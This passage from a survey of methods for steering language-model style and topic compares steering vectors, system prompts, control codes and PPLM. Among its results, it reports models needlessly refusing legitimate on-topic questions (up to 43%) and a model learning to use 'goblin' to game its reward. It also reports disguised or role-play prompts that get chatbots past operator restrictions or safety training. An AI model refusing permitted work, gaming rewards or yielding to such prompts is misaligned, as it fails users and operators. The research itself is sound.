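In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries written by thirteen models with up to 70 billion weights. They built each vector from only 100 contrasting samples. In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment score rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at a steering strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2.

Above a strength of 2, the models began to invent facts that suited the attribute, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated the same few words. Sentiment vectors caused more invention than readability vectors, and larger models tolerated stronger steering. These results are averages, so they don't show how many individual summaries moved the wrong way.

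One remedy is to steer only when necessary. At each token, the program finds where the current activations lie on the line between the two averages, with 0 for the average plain text and 1 for the average polite one. In the example, (1, 2) lies at 0.12, so the program adds the vector. Activations of (6, 5) lie at 1.28, beyond the average polite text, so the program doesn't add it. Braun and colleagues found that this rule reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control.

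Steering worked better when combined with a written instruction. A strength of 0.5 with the instruction changed the sentiment of Gemma's summaries about as much as a strength of 1.5 without it.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) limits steering to a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens. Steering a small group of heads in one layer was enough to control the persona, and it reduced coherence much less than steering the whole layer.

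### Topics

Vectors can steer both topic and style, but the evidence suggests that they are less effective for topic. In the summaries from the smallest Llama model, the topic score rose only from 0.14 to 0.16 at a strength of 1, and reached 0.25 at a strength of 2. This is a hard test because a summary can't move far from the subject of its article.

Xenos and colleagues tested steering vectors on open-ended replies. For concepts drawn from many subjects, the vectors scored 0.78 out of 2 on Llama 3.1 8B, below the 0.97 for a short written instruction. For emotions and personality traits, the vectors scored higher than the instruction. Staying on a topic requires particular facts and words at particular points in a reply, and a single fixed direction may not be able to supply them.

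### Several vectors at once

A developer who has one vector for "formal" and another for "inquisitive" can add both without needing examples that combine the two. However, the vectors often interfere with each other. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two styles, the average style score fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method. Scaling each vector to the same length before averaging kept the text most coherent. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the styles at all.

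Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, with both vectors at full strength.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Both traits show clearly | One trait weakens the other | Both traits weaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Only 35 of the 120 pairs of steerable traits worked as intended, and these are the pairs developers would most want vectors for. Lower strengths might have worked better, since two full-strength vectors can push the activations further than one.

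*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that measures such as the angle between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected another. Two behaviours can affect each other in opposite ways. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between the two vectors is the same in both cases, so it can't predict both results.

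### Over a long conversation

In a conversation, the model reads its own steered replies while the same vector is added again, so the effect can build up. Xenos and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, using settings chosen for a single reply. When the steering vector was an ordinary difference of averages, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the requested concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck repeating itself. With their corrected vectors, the share fell only from 93% to 80%.

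Measuring this kind of damage requires comparing the steered model with an unsteered one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes that measures of repetition tend to rise as any conversation gets longer, because there is more earlier text to repeat.

The effect of steering can also fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) describes a trained form of steering that changes the activations at every token. In a conversation of ten requests, the steered model's score for the wanted concept fell from 1.13 at the second turn to 0.69 at the tenth, still well above an unsteered model's 0.16. Training used only single replies, which may partly explain the decline.

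A chat model's manner can drift even without steering. *The Assistant Axis* computed a vector pointing towards a model's default manner by taking its average activations in that manner and subtracting the average for many other roles, such as pirate and oracle. It then measured three models' positions along this vector in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked whether the model was self-aware.

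To prevent this, the researchers set a minimum position τ along the vector and corrected the activations only when they fell below it. With v scaled to length 1, the rule is

h' = h + v × max(τ − h·v, 0)

where h·v is the score described earlier. In the two-number example, activations of (1, 2) score 2.0. If τ is 3, the program adds 1 × (0.8, 0.6) to get (1.8, 2.6), which scores exactly 3. Activations of (5, 4) score 6.4, so they stay as they are.

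They applied the rule to 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to get round safety training fell by nearly 60%. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Diallo et al. and Subbiah et al. checked that steered text remained comprehensible or coherent, but did not test abilities like these. The same rule could in principle keep a model cheerful or formal if a persona vector replaced the Assistant vector, but the experiments covered only the default character.

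## Written instructions: asking for the style or topic in the prompt

Someone who wants a cheerful reply from a current chat assistant can ask for one, without first collecting cheerful dialogues or changing the model's weights. This works because of instruction tuning, a stage after pretraining in which the model learns from a large collection of requests paired with suitable responses. Crowdworkers wrote some of these collections and language models wrote others, according to *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024).

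The training resembles training on control codes, with a sentence in place of the tag. A model can learn ten tags separately, but with many thousands of differently worded requests it does better using the meanings of the words, which it has largely learned in pretraining. It can then follow a request for a style that no training example mentioned, much as Krause and colleagues' model responded to new topic labels such as "climate". People still have to supply requests and responses, but the same collection can be used for every attribute.

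Suppose a user mentions getting soaked on the way to work, and a developer wants the reply to be cheerful. The developer can put that wish into the input in three ways:

| Form | What the model reads before the user's remark | What has to exist already |
|---|---|---|
| Control code | The tag "cheerful" | A model trained on replies with that tag |
| Example turns | A few other remarks with cheerful replies, such as a missed bus answered by "More time for coffee!" | A capable model and a few examples |
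| Instruction | "Be cheerful, but don't joke about anything serious." | A model trained to follow instructions |

Only the instruction includes an exception for serious subjects. To make the same exception, control codes would need a second tag, and the examples would have to include a sad remark with a serious reply.

A system prompt, the written instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message, works like a control code that can be written in any words. It conditions every reply on an attribute, and the developer can change it at any time. Developers can learn what an ordinary control code covers by reading the labelled replies that define it. But the meaning of "cheerful" in a system prompt depends on all the text used in pretraining and on how the model's makers trained it afterwards, so developers can only find out what the word does by testing it.

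### Personality settings in current assistants

ChatGPT offers a choice of seven personalities: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's help page shows how each might answer the same question. On whether ants farm fungi, the Efficient reply gives the facts in four short sentences, while the Cynical one adds that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks. Even these chosen samples match the personality descriptions only loosely. OpenAI describes the Professional personality's language as formal, but its sample advice for a rainy day starts with "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here".

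Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have also been able to ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. These four controls have three positions each, which makes 567 possible settings when combined with the seven personalities. Training a separate control code for each setting would take about a million labelled replies at Image-Chat's rate of 1,850 examples per style.

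Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has "output styles", such as Concise and Explanatory, and users can write their own. *Output styles* explains that the program sends the style's instructions to the model with every request. It warns that "nothing enforces it", and points users to other features for anything that must happen every time. Anthropic is replacing the menu of styles in the Claude chat app. *Styles are moving to skills* explains that each user's custom styles will become skills, which the user switches on by typing a command. Most of the ready-made styles will disappear, but users can describe the same behaviour in their general instructions.

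Similarly, Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026) announces that the style and tone preferences users could already save for Docs now also apply in Gmail, Slides, Sheets, Drive and Chat. Users can also create a Gem, a version of Gemini with its own name and instructions. Google's *Use Gems in Gemini Apps* suggests typing a few words and letting Gemini expand them into fuller instructions.

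### Exaggeration and degree

A personality may depend on more than its written instructions. ChatGPT used to have one called Nerdy, whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company had also trained its models with a reward for this personality. The prompt as published doesn't mention goblins, but Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies and contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other replies.

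OpenAI's staff compared answers to the same training tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". The model had learned to use a word that earned extra reward, much as Madotto and colleagues' negative adapter relied on "horrible". The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI suggests that later training on the model's own replies reinforced the habit.

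OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training and still had the habit. The quickest remedy was to add an instruction against it to the prompt of Codex, the company's programming assistant.

Written instructions also give only rough control over degree. A developer can set a steering vector's strength α to any value, whereas "slightly warmer" has no fixed size and may have a different effect on the next version of the model. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* gives one sample reply for "more" and one for "less" of each characteristic, which show the direction of the change but not its size. For less warmth, the model is supposed to keep the reply as long and complete as before, presumably because a cooler tone can otherwise shorten its answers.

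### Drift over a long conversation

A system prompt may lose influence as the conversation grows. One proposed cause is that its share of the model's attention shrinks as text is added. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token instruction would get a third of it after 200 tokens of conversation and 1% after 9,900. Real attention is far from even, so this only illustrates the direction of the effect. The model's own replies may weaken the prompt's influence further, since a few plain replies in the history act as examples of a plain style.

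*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. Newer models still drift. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave personas to seven models and found that the personas faded over the dialogue, especially when the model also had a task to complete. The replies became increasingly like those of the same model without a persona. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test based on requests from real conversations, found that models also followed ordinary instructions less accurately as the conversation went on, even when there was only one. Accuracy fell much further when users added several instructions one after another.

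To find out whether reminders help, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, all four models rated the student's latest behaviour for 18 symptoms, without seeing the persona's description. Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of reminder with no reminder at all:

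| Reminder | Reduction in the estimated rate of drift |
|---|---|
| Two fixed sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
| The complete persona prompt again | 35–38% |
| New instructions naming the behaviours to correct | 87% |

Each reminder stayed in the input for only one reply. On a fixed schedule, the first two kinds were therefore present for only 3 of the student's 14 replies, which makes their effect impressive. Adding reminders only once the ratings showed drift worked no better than the fixed schedule.

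The 87% calls for more caution because the model that wrote those instructions received the same ratings for each symptom that were used to measure the result, so it could correct exactly what the judges were scoring. The experiment also measured symptoms in a simulated student. A cheerful or formal tone may be easier to maintain, because it can show in almost any sentence.

An assistant's default manner can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* found little drift in programming conversations, but *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in much longer sessions, including one of 9,643 steps. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Summarising the earlier part of a session to save space did not reliably undo the drift. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens before the next request brought back more of the usual manner in every model.

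An instruction can also be cut from the model's input. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) limited a model's input to 8,192 tokens and discarded the oldest text first. The model lost the style at turn 36, when the system prompt was discarded. Repeating the prompt kept the style but filled the limit by turn 23. A program avoids both problems if it always keeps one copy of the system prompt and discards old conversation instead.

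### When the user asks for something else

The operator, the company that builds a chatbot, writes the system prompt, but a user may want something different. For tone, following the user's preference is usually harmless. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that saved memories and instructions in the conversation can override the chosen personality, and that ChatGPT will write an email or a piece of code to fit the request rather than the personality. An operator who needs a fixed tone may not be able to rely on a written instruction, because Castillo and colleagues found with a small chat model that text added to the user's message can largely cancel it.

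Giving way is a bigger problem when the operator has restricted the topic. A bank may want its chatbot to discuss only accounts, but a user may ask it for medical advice or help with homework. Sreedhar and colleagues mention a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar. A restricted chatbot can fail by straying from its subject or by refusing a question it should answer. Developers have to measure both failures, because a chatbot that refused every question would never stray.

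Sreedhar and colleagues generated training data for this problem with GPT-4 Turbo. The model generated 60 scenarios, such as booking an eye test, in each of nine fields, and wrote a detailed system prompt for each scenario. It then wrote two conversations per scenario that kept to the prompt, 1,080 in all. For each conversation, it also wrote five "distractors", which are user messages that try to change the subject, and chose where to insert them. The reply to every distractor was a stock apology saying that the chatbot could only answer questions related to the scenario. Nobody had to label the messages, because GPT-4 Turbo had written each one to be off-topic.

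The researchers trained a 43-billion-weight NVIDIA model on these conversations, leaving out banking, and then tested it on banking. They also made a second training set with Mixtral, an open model. For a harder test, two experts wrote 100 distractors by hand. The table gives the error rates:

| Model | Strayed, GPT-4 distractors | Strayed, human distractors | Refused a proper turn, human test |
|---|---|---|---|
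| GPT-4 Turbo | 26.0% | 47.5% | 0.3% |
| NVIDIA model before this training | 77.1% | 89.9% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the GPT-4 set | 0.8% | 25.3% | 0.5% |
| Trained on the Mixtral set | 0.2% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The training carried over to a field it had not covered, so a developer with a new topic needs a new system prompt but no new labelled dialogues. The gap between the two kinds of distractor shows how easy the synthetic ones were. When a user has just booked a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is obviously off-topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami seems a natural next step. The scoring somewhat favoured the trained models, because a program detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry", which those models had learned to use, and could miss refusals worded differently.

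### Straying and needless refusal in newer models

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested newer models as 21 different chatbots, including a bank's assistant and a medical scheduler. Each system prompt listed what the chatbot should and shouldn't discuss, with examples and a stock refusal. The off-topic questions were 3,351 multiple-choice exam questions. For each chatbot, a language model also rewrote them to look relevant while keeping the same answer. A geometry problem for the bank's assistant, for example, might become a question about the floor plan of a branch. The English results were:

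| Model | Refused a proper question | Answered a plain off-topic question | Answered a disguised one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 1.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

The best models of 2025 could therefore stay on topic fairly well from written instructions alone. Needless refusals are probably more common in practice than in this test, because Lei and colleagues checked for them using only questions that all three annotators agreed were on topic, which left out borderline ones. The harm from straying off topic depends on the chatbot. A bank's chatbot does little harm by answering a geometry problem, but Lei and colleagues treat such an answer as a sign that the model could break more important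 rules too.

Letting a model reason before it answers did not reliably keep it on topic. The reasoning version of Qwen3 answered plain off-topic questions more often at five of the seven sizes tested and less often at the other two.

Some models stayed on topic much more often when the user's message was followed by a reminder to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. With the reminder, the share of disguised off-topic questions that Llama 3.3 answered fell from 95.8% to 14.6%, and its refusals of proper questions rose only to 1.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share answered fell from 62.7% to 6.2%, but refusals of proper questions rose from 3.3% to 43.4%. If 200 of 10,000 messages to Gemini were disguised off-topic questions and the rest were proper, the reminder would prevent about 113 off-topic answers but cause some 3,900 extra refusals of proper questions.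 The same reminder made Mistral (24B) refuse 81% of proper questions in Hindi, but only 20% in English.

A model that has answered one off-topic question is more likely to answer another. Lei and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, acting as a personnel department's assistant, a disguised off-topic question that it was known to answer, followed by a new off-topic one. Its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. The first off-topic answer was now part of the dialogue history, where it probably worked like an example turn. Deleting detected off-topic answers from the history might therefore help.

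A developer can also use a separate filter to block off-topic messages before they reach the chatbot. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for rules of this kind, has its own programming language, but a model that follows instructions can work from a description in plain English. Sreedhar and colleagues tried their trained model as a filter for toxic messages, using the instructions written for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. It did about as well as Llama Guard on one standard test, without being trained specifically for that job. Filtering by topic is harder in one respect, because the filter needs the dialogue history as well as the latest message. Without the history, "What about the one in Miami?" could refer to a bank branch or a beach.

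## What happened when the methods were tested side by side

A fair comparison of control methods would use one base model, one attribute and one judge, and give every method the same number of attempts. Niu and Bansal came close to this with politeness. They applied Fusion (averaging with a polite language model), the scaled politeness token and reinforcement learning to a single dialogue model, and all three methods relied on the same politeness classifier.

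They also tested two systems that only retrieve existing lines. One searches the film-script lines that the classifier scored above 0.8 and returns the line whose words best match the conversation. The other chooses among the ten stock phrases in the same way. For each of 300 conversations, two crowdworkers saw all six replies together in random order and rated each reply from 1 to 5.

| System | Politeness | Dialogue quality | Classifier's average politeness score |
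|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue model alone | 3.11 | 3.42 | 0.49 |
| Fusion | 3.23 | 3.05 | 0.61 |
| Scaled politeness token | 3.63 | 3.39 | 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.61 |
| Retrieved polite lines | 3.57 | 3.15 | 0.88 |
| Ten stock phrases | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.93 |

Only the token and reinforcement learning made replies clearly more polite without lowering quality. The quality of reinforcement learning's replies was also higher than that of Fusion and both retrieval systems, and the differences were statistically significant. The retrieved lines are fluent because screenwriters wrote them, but a line that shares words with a conversation may still not be a good reply to it.

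Each method ran at only one strength, after light tuning. Fusion could have given the polite model less weight, but it gained so little politeness at half weight that a lower weight would hardly have helped. Niu and Bansal also measure balance by the gap between the two ratings. This is a poor measure, because a system rated 1 on both would have a perfect gap of zero.

The classifier scored the retrieved lines well above the replies generated with the token, but people found the token-generated replies slightly more polite. The retrieval system had selected its lines for their high classifier scores, so they were guaranteed to score well.

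### PPLM against control codes and reinforcement learning

Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with Salesforce's CTRL, which uses control codes, and with weighted decoding, which gave words on a topic list a fixed bonus. People judged 51.7% of PPLM's passages to be on topic, 50.0% of CTRL's and 35.7% of those from weighted decoding. CTRL's average covers only five of the seven topics, because it had no suitable codes for the other two.

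| Topic | CTRL | PPLM, best of several | Weighted decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 100% | 54.2% | 28.3% |
| Politics | 50% | 69.4% | 35.0% |
| Science | 40% | 61.7% | 40.0% |
| Computers | 35% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| Legal | 25% | 40.6% | 63.3% |
| Space | no code | 45.0% | 10.0% |
| Military | no code | 27.2% | 33.3% |

Judges who saw passages from PPLM and CTRL side by side, on the five topics the models shared, rated 56.0% of PPLM's passages and 50.0% of CTRL's as on topic. Each model supplied 100 passages, so chance could explain this gap. CTRL's average also depends heavily on its result for religion, for which the researchers used its "Christianity" code.

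Weighted decoding did best on legal topics, perhaps because a few words such as "court" can make a passage sound legal. It did worst on space, a word with several meanings. PPLM also had trouble with that word, and once described a pizza restaurant with "two additional space spaces".

In the direct comparison, CTRL produced the right sentiment slightly more often than PPLM, 76.7% to 70.0%, a difference of two passages out of 30. But PPLM kept the best of several passages, while CTRL wrote only one. With a single attempt, only 39.6% of PPLM's passages had the right sentiment, so CTRL would probably have won easily if each had made a single attempt. However, CTRL is nearly five times the size of the GPT-2 model that PPLM steered.

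PPLM's largest win was over the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning to write positive text. People judged 84.4% of PPLM's passages positive and 13.3% of the other model's. The paper's appendix gives 26.7% for the other model, twice as much but still far below PPLM. Dathathri and colleagues may have got 13.3% by mistakenly averaging over two sentiments, since they tested this model only on positive text.

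The test suited PPLM much better, however. Ziegler and colleagues had trained their model on longer excerpts from books, whereas Dathathri and colleagues gave it openings of a few words, such as "The chicken" or "The lake". The model's high perplexity (217, against 47 for PPLM) suggests that it handled these openings badly. It also had no selection step, although its reward model could have picked the best of several passages, as PPLM's classifier did. The result shows that a model that had done well on book excerpts did poorly on a new kind of input. It is weak evidence about reinforcement learning for text with short openings, because nobody trained a reinforcement-learning model for that test.

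### Two sentiments or 217 styles

Smith and colleagues tested PPLM and control codes on the same base model, the 2.7-billion-weight BlenderBot. They first repeated the sentiment test with two targets, very positive and very negative, after further training on film reviews. They then tried to produce each of the 217 Image-Chat styles in replies to ordinary conversations. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target sentiment or style.

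| Method | Two sentiments | 217 styles |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| No steering, best of ten | 73.3% | 1.0% |
| PPLM, one attempt | 66.7% | 0.7% |
| PPLM, best of ten | 76.7% | 1.7% |
| Control codes, one attempt | 82.2% | 7.1% |

Control codes and PPLM differed by five texts out of 90 in the test with two sentiments. In the test with 217 styles, control codes matched the target more than four times as often as PPLM. Both methods' match rates in the style test are lower than they would be in normal use, because every reply had to begin with the first three words of a human reply in some other style. Control codes were also much faster, taking 1.7 seconds per reply in the style test against 45.6 for PPLM, and 3.0 seconds against 69.4 in the sentiment test.

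PPLM steered at least as strongly in the second test as in the first, measured by the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). On two sentiments, PPLM with selection raised the odds from 1 to 3.3. On 217 styles, it raised them from 0.0046 to 0.017, a factor of 3.7. Tripling or quadrupling the odds raises a 50% chance to 75% or 80%, but leaves a one-in-217 chance below 2%. Control codes multiplied the odds by 4.6 in the first test and by about 17 in the second.

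Selection has the same difficulty when there are many styles. About half of uncontrolled texts have the right sentiment, so a batch of ten nearly always contains some. But if one reply in 217 has the right style, a batch of ten contains such a reply only 4.5% of the time.

Steering towards one of 217 styles also requires a classifier that can distinguish between similar styles, such as "Kind", "Caring" and "Warm". PPLM uses a one-layer classifier for this, whereas training with control codes adjusts all 2.7 billion weights, so the model can learn the typical wording of each style. The model learned common styles better, and the correlation between a style's share of the training data and its success rate was 0.66.

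The scoring favoured control codes to some extent, because it used the same kind of classifier that had labelled their training data. PPLM's classifier was trained on the original Image-Chat labels, so it may have separated the styles slightly differently. People didn't judge PPLM's replies, so there is no human comparison of the two methods for these styles.

PPLM's main advantage was faster training, and this too depended on the number of styles. For two sentiments, its classifier took 0.4 hours to train on eight graphics cards, while the model with control codes took 10.5 hours. For 217 styles, the classifier took 13.5 hours and the model with control codes 9.6, although the classifier used far less memory. Even with two sentiments, PPLM uses more computing time overall after about 4,400 texts, because it saves about 81 hours of one card's time in training but adds 66 seconds per text.

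Smith and colleagues tried a third method, retrieve-and-style-transfer. A retrieval model finds an existing reply that suits the conversation, and the generator receives the dialogue history, this reply and the name of a style. Supplying a suitable reply was meant to let the generator focus on style, but it weakened control. In Image-Chat conversations, 15.8% of replies had the right style, compared with 16.7% for the same generator without retrieval. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 3.3% with retrieval and 5.7% without.

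The generator sometimes just copied the retrieved reply. When asked for a "Rustic" answer about its weekend, it repeated the retrieved line word for word and added "(I live in the country)". Smith and colleagues did not test whether retrieval made the replies more relevant. They point out that a developer could combine a retrieval system with a ready-made style-transfer model without retraining, which might justify somewhat weaker control.

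### Instructions, fine-tuning and steering vectors

These early studies did not test written instructions, because their models couldn't follow them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared instructions with fine-tuning and steering on two chat versions of Gemma 2, one with 2 billion weights and one with 9 billion. It tested whether each method could get the models to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated requests, using 500 concepts in all.

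The training methods had 144 examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept, and the ones without it were the chat model's ordinary answers. The data cost less than $0.00006 per example, or under a cent per concept. A language model also wrote the instruction for each concept.

A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the request and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that describes the bridge well but ignores the request scores zero. For steering, the researchers chose the best strength on five requests and tested it on five others. The table averages two sets of results for each model.

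| Method | Gemma 2 (2B) | Gemma 2 (9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a small trained change to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA adapter | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector improved by training | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering vector from a difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

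Instructions tied with the best fine-tuning method on the smaller Gemma model but scored much higher on the larger one. Today's assistants follow instructions far better than either model, so the gap has probably grown. The simple steering vector got less than half the score of one trained on the same examples.

That simple vector was nevertheless one of the best ways to detect a concept. It scored a text containing the concept higher than one without it about 94% of the time. A linear classifier detected concepts equally well but scored only 0.10 at steering. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be of little use for making a model express it.

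Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabelled features using users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, so that a feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" was labelled "baseball". They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, features from several forums steered about as well as the LoRA adapters in *AxBench*, though still not as well as instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with instructions somewhat unfair because the model was trained to follow them. But that training is a good reason for a developer who only wants the attribute to use instructions.

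Steering vectors work better for broad traits than for specific characters or public figures. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, the average trait score was 90.8 out of 100 with steering and 87.9 with a one-line instruction. For characters such as pirates and vegan advocates, steering scored 67.1 and the instruction scored 88.7. For public figures such as Marie Curie, the scores were 51.4 and 89.1. As with topics, a fixed steering vector may not supply the necessary facts.

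Steering also made the answers worse, which the trait scores don't measure. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while answers produced with instructions averaged about 80 and 88. These averages cover all trials, so they may include steering strengths that no developer would choose.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality, sentiment and features of language. Steering could match or beat instructions when the request was broad, but fell far behind as requests became more detailed. Instructions worked about equally well at every level of detail, and adding a few examples improved them. This helps explain why steering vectors did poorly in *AxBench*, where many concepts were narrow.

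Better steering can work as well as instructions for broad traits. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that imitates an instruction's effect on the activations and varies the strength from token to token. Its best version, applied to all layers, beat instructions on all three models in a test of persona traits, and a simpler version with constant strength beat them on two. However, the method could not reproduce every type of instruction in IFEval, a set of precise instructions that a program can check.

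Few side-by-side comparisons include preference training. Maiya and colleagues report that their character training, which combined preference training with text the model wrote about itself, shaped an assistant's persona more effectively than system prompts or activation steering.

### How far to trust the scores

An inaccurate classifier usually makes the differences between methods look smaller than they are. Suppose that 90% of one method's replies and 50% of another's are polite, and that a classifier correctly labels 70% of polite replies and 70% of plain ones. It will label 66% of the first method's replies and 50% of the second's as polite. The better method still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 16. Smith and colleagues' classifier identified the assigned style in only 13.0% of human-written replies, so the 7.1% for control codes is a better result than it looks.

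The ranking of two methods can change if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Suppose 60% of method A's replies and 70% of method B's are polite. A has learned to use words that the judge tends to label as polite, so the judge recognises 95% of A's polite replies but only 60% of B's. If it also mislabels 30% of each method's other replies as polite, it will report 69% for A and 51% for B. This can happen whenever the judge has also been used to label a method's training data, supply its reward or pick the best of its attempts.

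A classifier trained on separate data can still favour one method. In Dathathri and colleagues' sentiment test, an independent classifier rated 96.6% of CTRL's passages correct, while people rated 76.7% correct. The figures for PPLM were much closer, at 78.8% and 73.7%. The researchers had used CTRL's code for reviews, and the classifier was trained on film reviews, so CTRL was producing the kind of text that best suited the classifier. The classifier also had to label every passage positive or negative, whereas people could answer "neither". It rated 52.2% of the uncontrolled GPT-2's passages correct, while people accepted only 19.3%.

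Human judgments of a method also depend on which method it is compared with. PPLM's success rate on sentiment was 61.1% when people saw its passages beside those from weighted decoding, 70.0% beside CTRL's and 84.4% beside the reinforcement-learned model's. Part of the increase to 84.4% may come from testing only positive text in that comparison, but a passage probably also seems more positive beside a strange one. Percentages from different pairings therefore aren't directly comparable.

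Language models now do most of the judging, and researchers often check them on only a few attributes. Subbiah and colleagues scored 36 writing styles with the judge from the original work on persona vectors. Researchers had compared that judge with human ratings for only three traits, such as evil, which doesn't guarantee that it agrees with people about styles such as whimsy. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the *AxBench* judge gave some answers a concept score of zero although the text matched the concept closely or exactly. In a small trial, students gave somewhat higher scores than a judge model did, but there was no clear bias towards one method.

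Most of these tests also stop after one reply. *AxBench*, for example, allowed a single reply of up to 128 tokens. Since the effects of instructions and steering vectors can change over a long conversation, the best method for one reply may not be the best after twenty turns.

### What one new attribute requires

The methods differ more clearly in the resources they need than in quality. The table shows what a developer needs to add one attribute to an existing model. The figures come from experiments on different models and hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

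| Method | Labels or examples | Training | Cost per reply | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control code | A label for every training reply, which a classifier can supply | The whole model (about 10 hours on eight graphics cards for BlenderBot) | Same as the base model | Weights |
| Reinforcement learning from a classifier | Labelled sentences (5,480 for politeness) | A classifier and the whole model | Same as the base model | Weights |
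| Reinforcement learning from human choices | About 5,000 comparisons | A reward model and the whole model | Same as the base model | Weights |
| Preference training on synthetic pairs | About ten written statements, some prompts and a model that can already show the style | A LoRA adapter | Same as the base model, once merged | Weights |
| Weighted decoding with helper models | About 650 to 5,000 texts with the attribute, and as many without | Two small models (from half a minute each) | 2 to 4 times the base model | Next-word probabilities |
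| PPLM | A word list or labelled sentences | None for a word list, otherwise a one-layer classifier | About 20 to 270 times the base model | Weights and activations |
| Adapter trained on PPLM's replies | As for PPLM, plus about 900 unlabelled dialogue histories | An adapter, after PPLM has answered each history | Slightly more than the base model | Weights and activations |
| Steering vector | A description, or 100 to 150 examples that a model can write | None, but finding the best layer and strength can take hours | Almost the same as the base model | Activations |
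| Written instruction | None | None | Reading the extra text | Text input only |

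## What else changes when the style is changed

Most of the comparisons above measured whether a reply had the requested attribute and still read well, but not whether it was as accurate or complete as it would have been without the style. Later experiments checked this and found that changing a model's style usually changes something else too. Sometimes only the length of the reply changes, but the facts it states can change as well.

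### Training models to be warm

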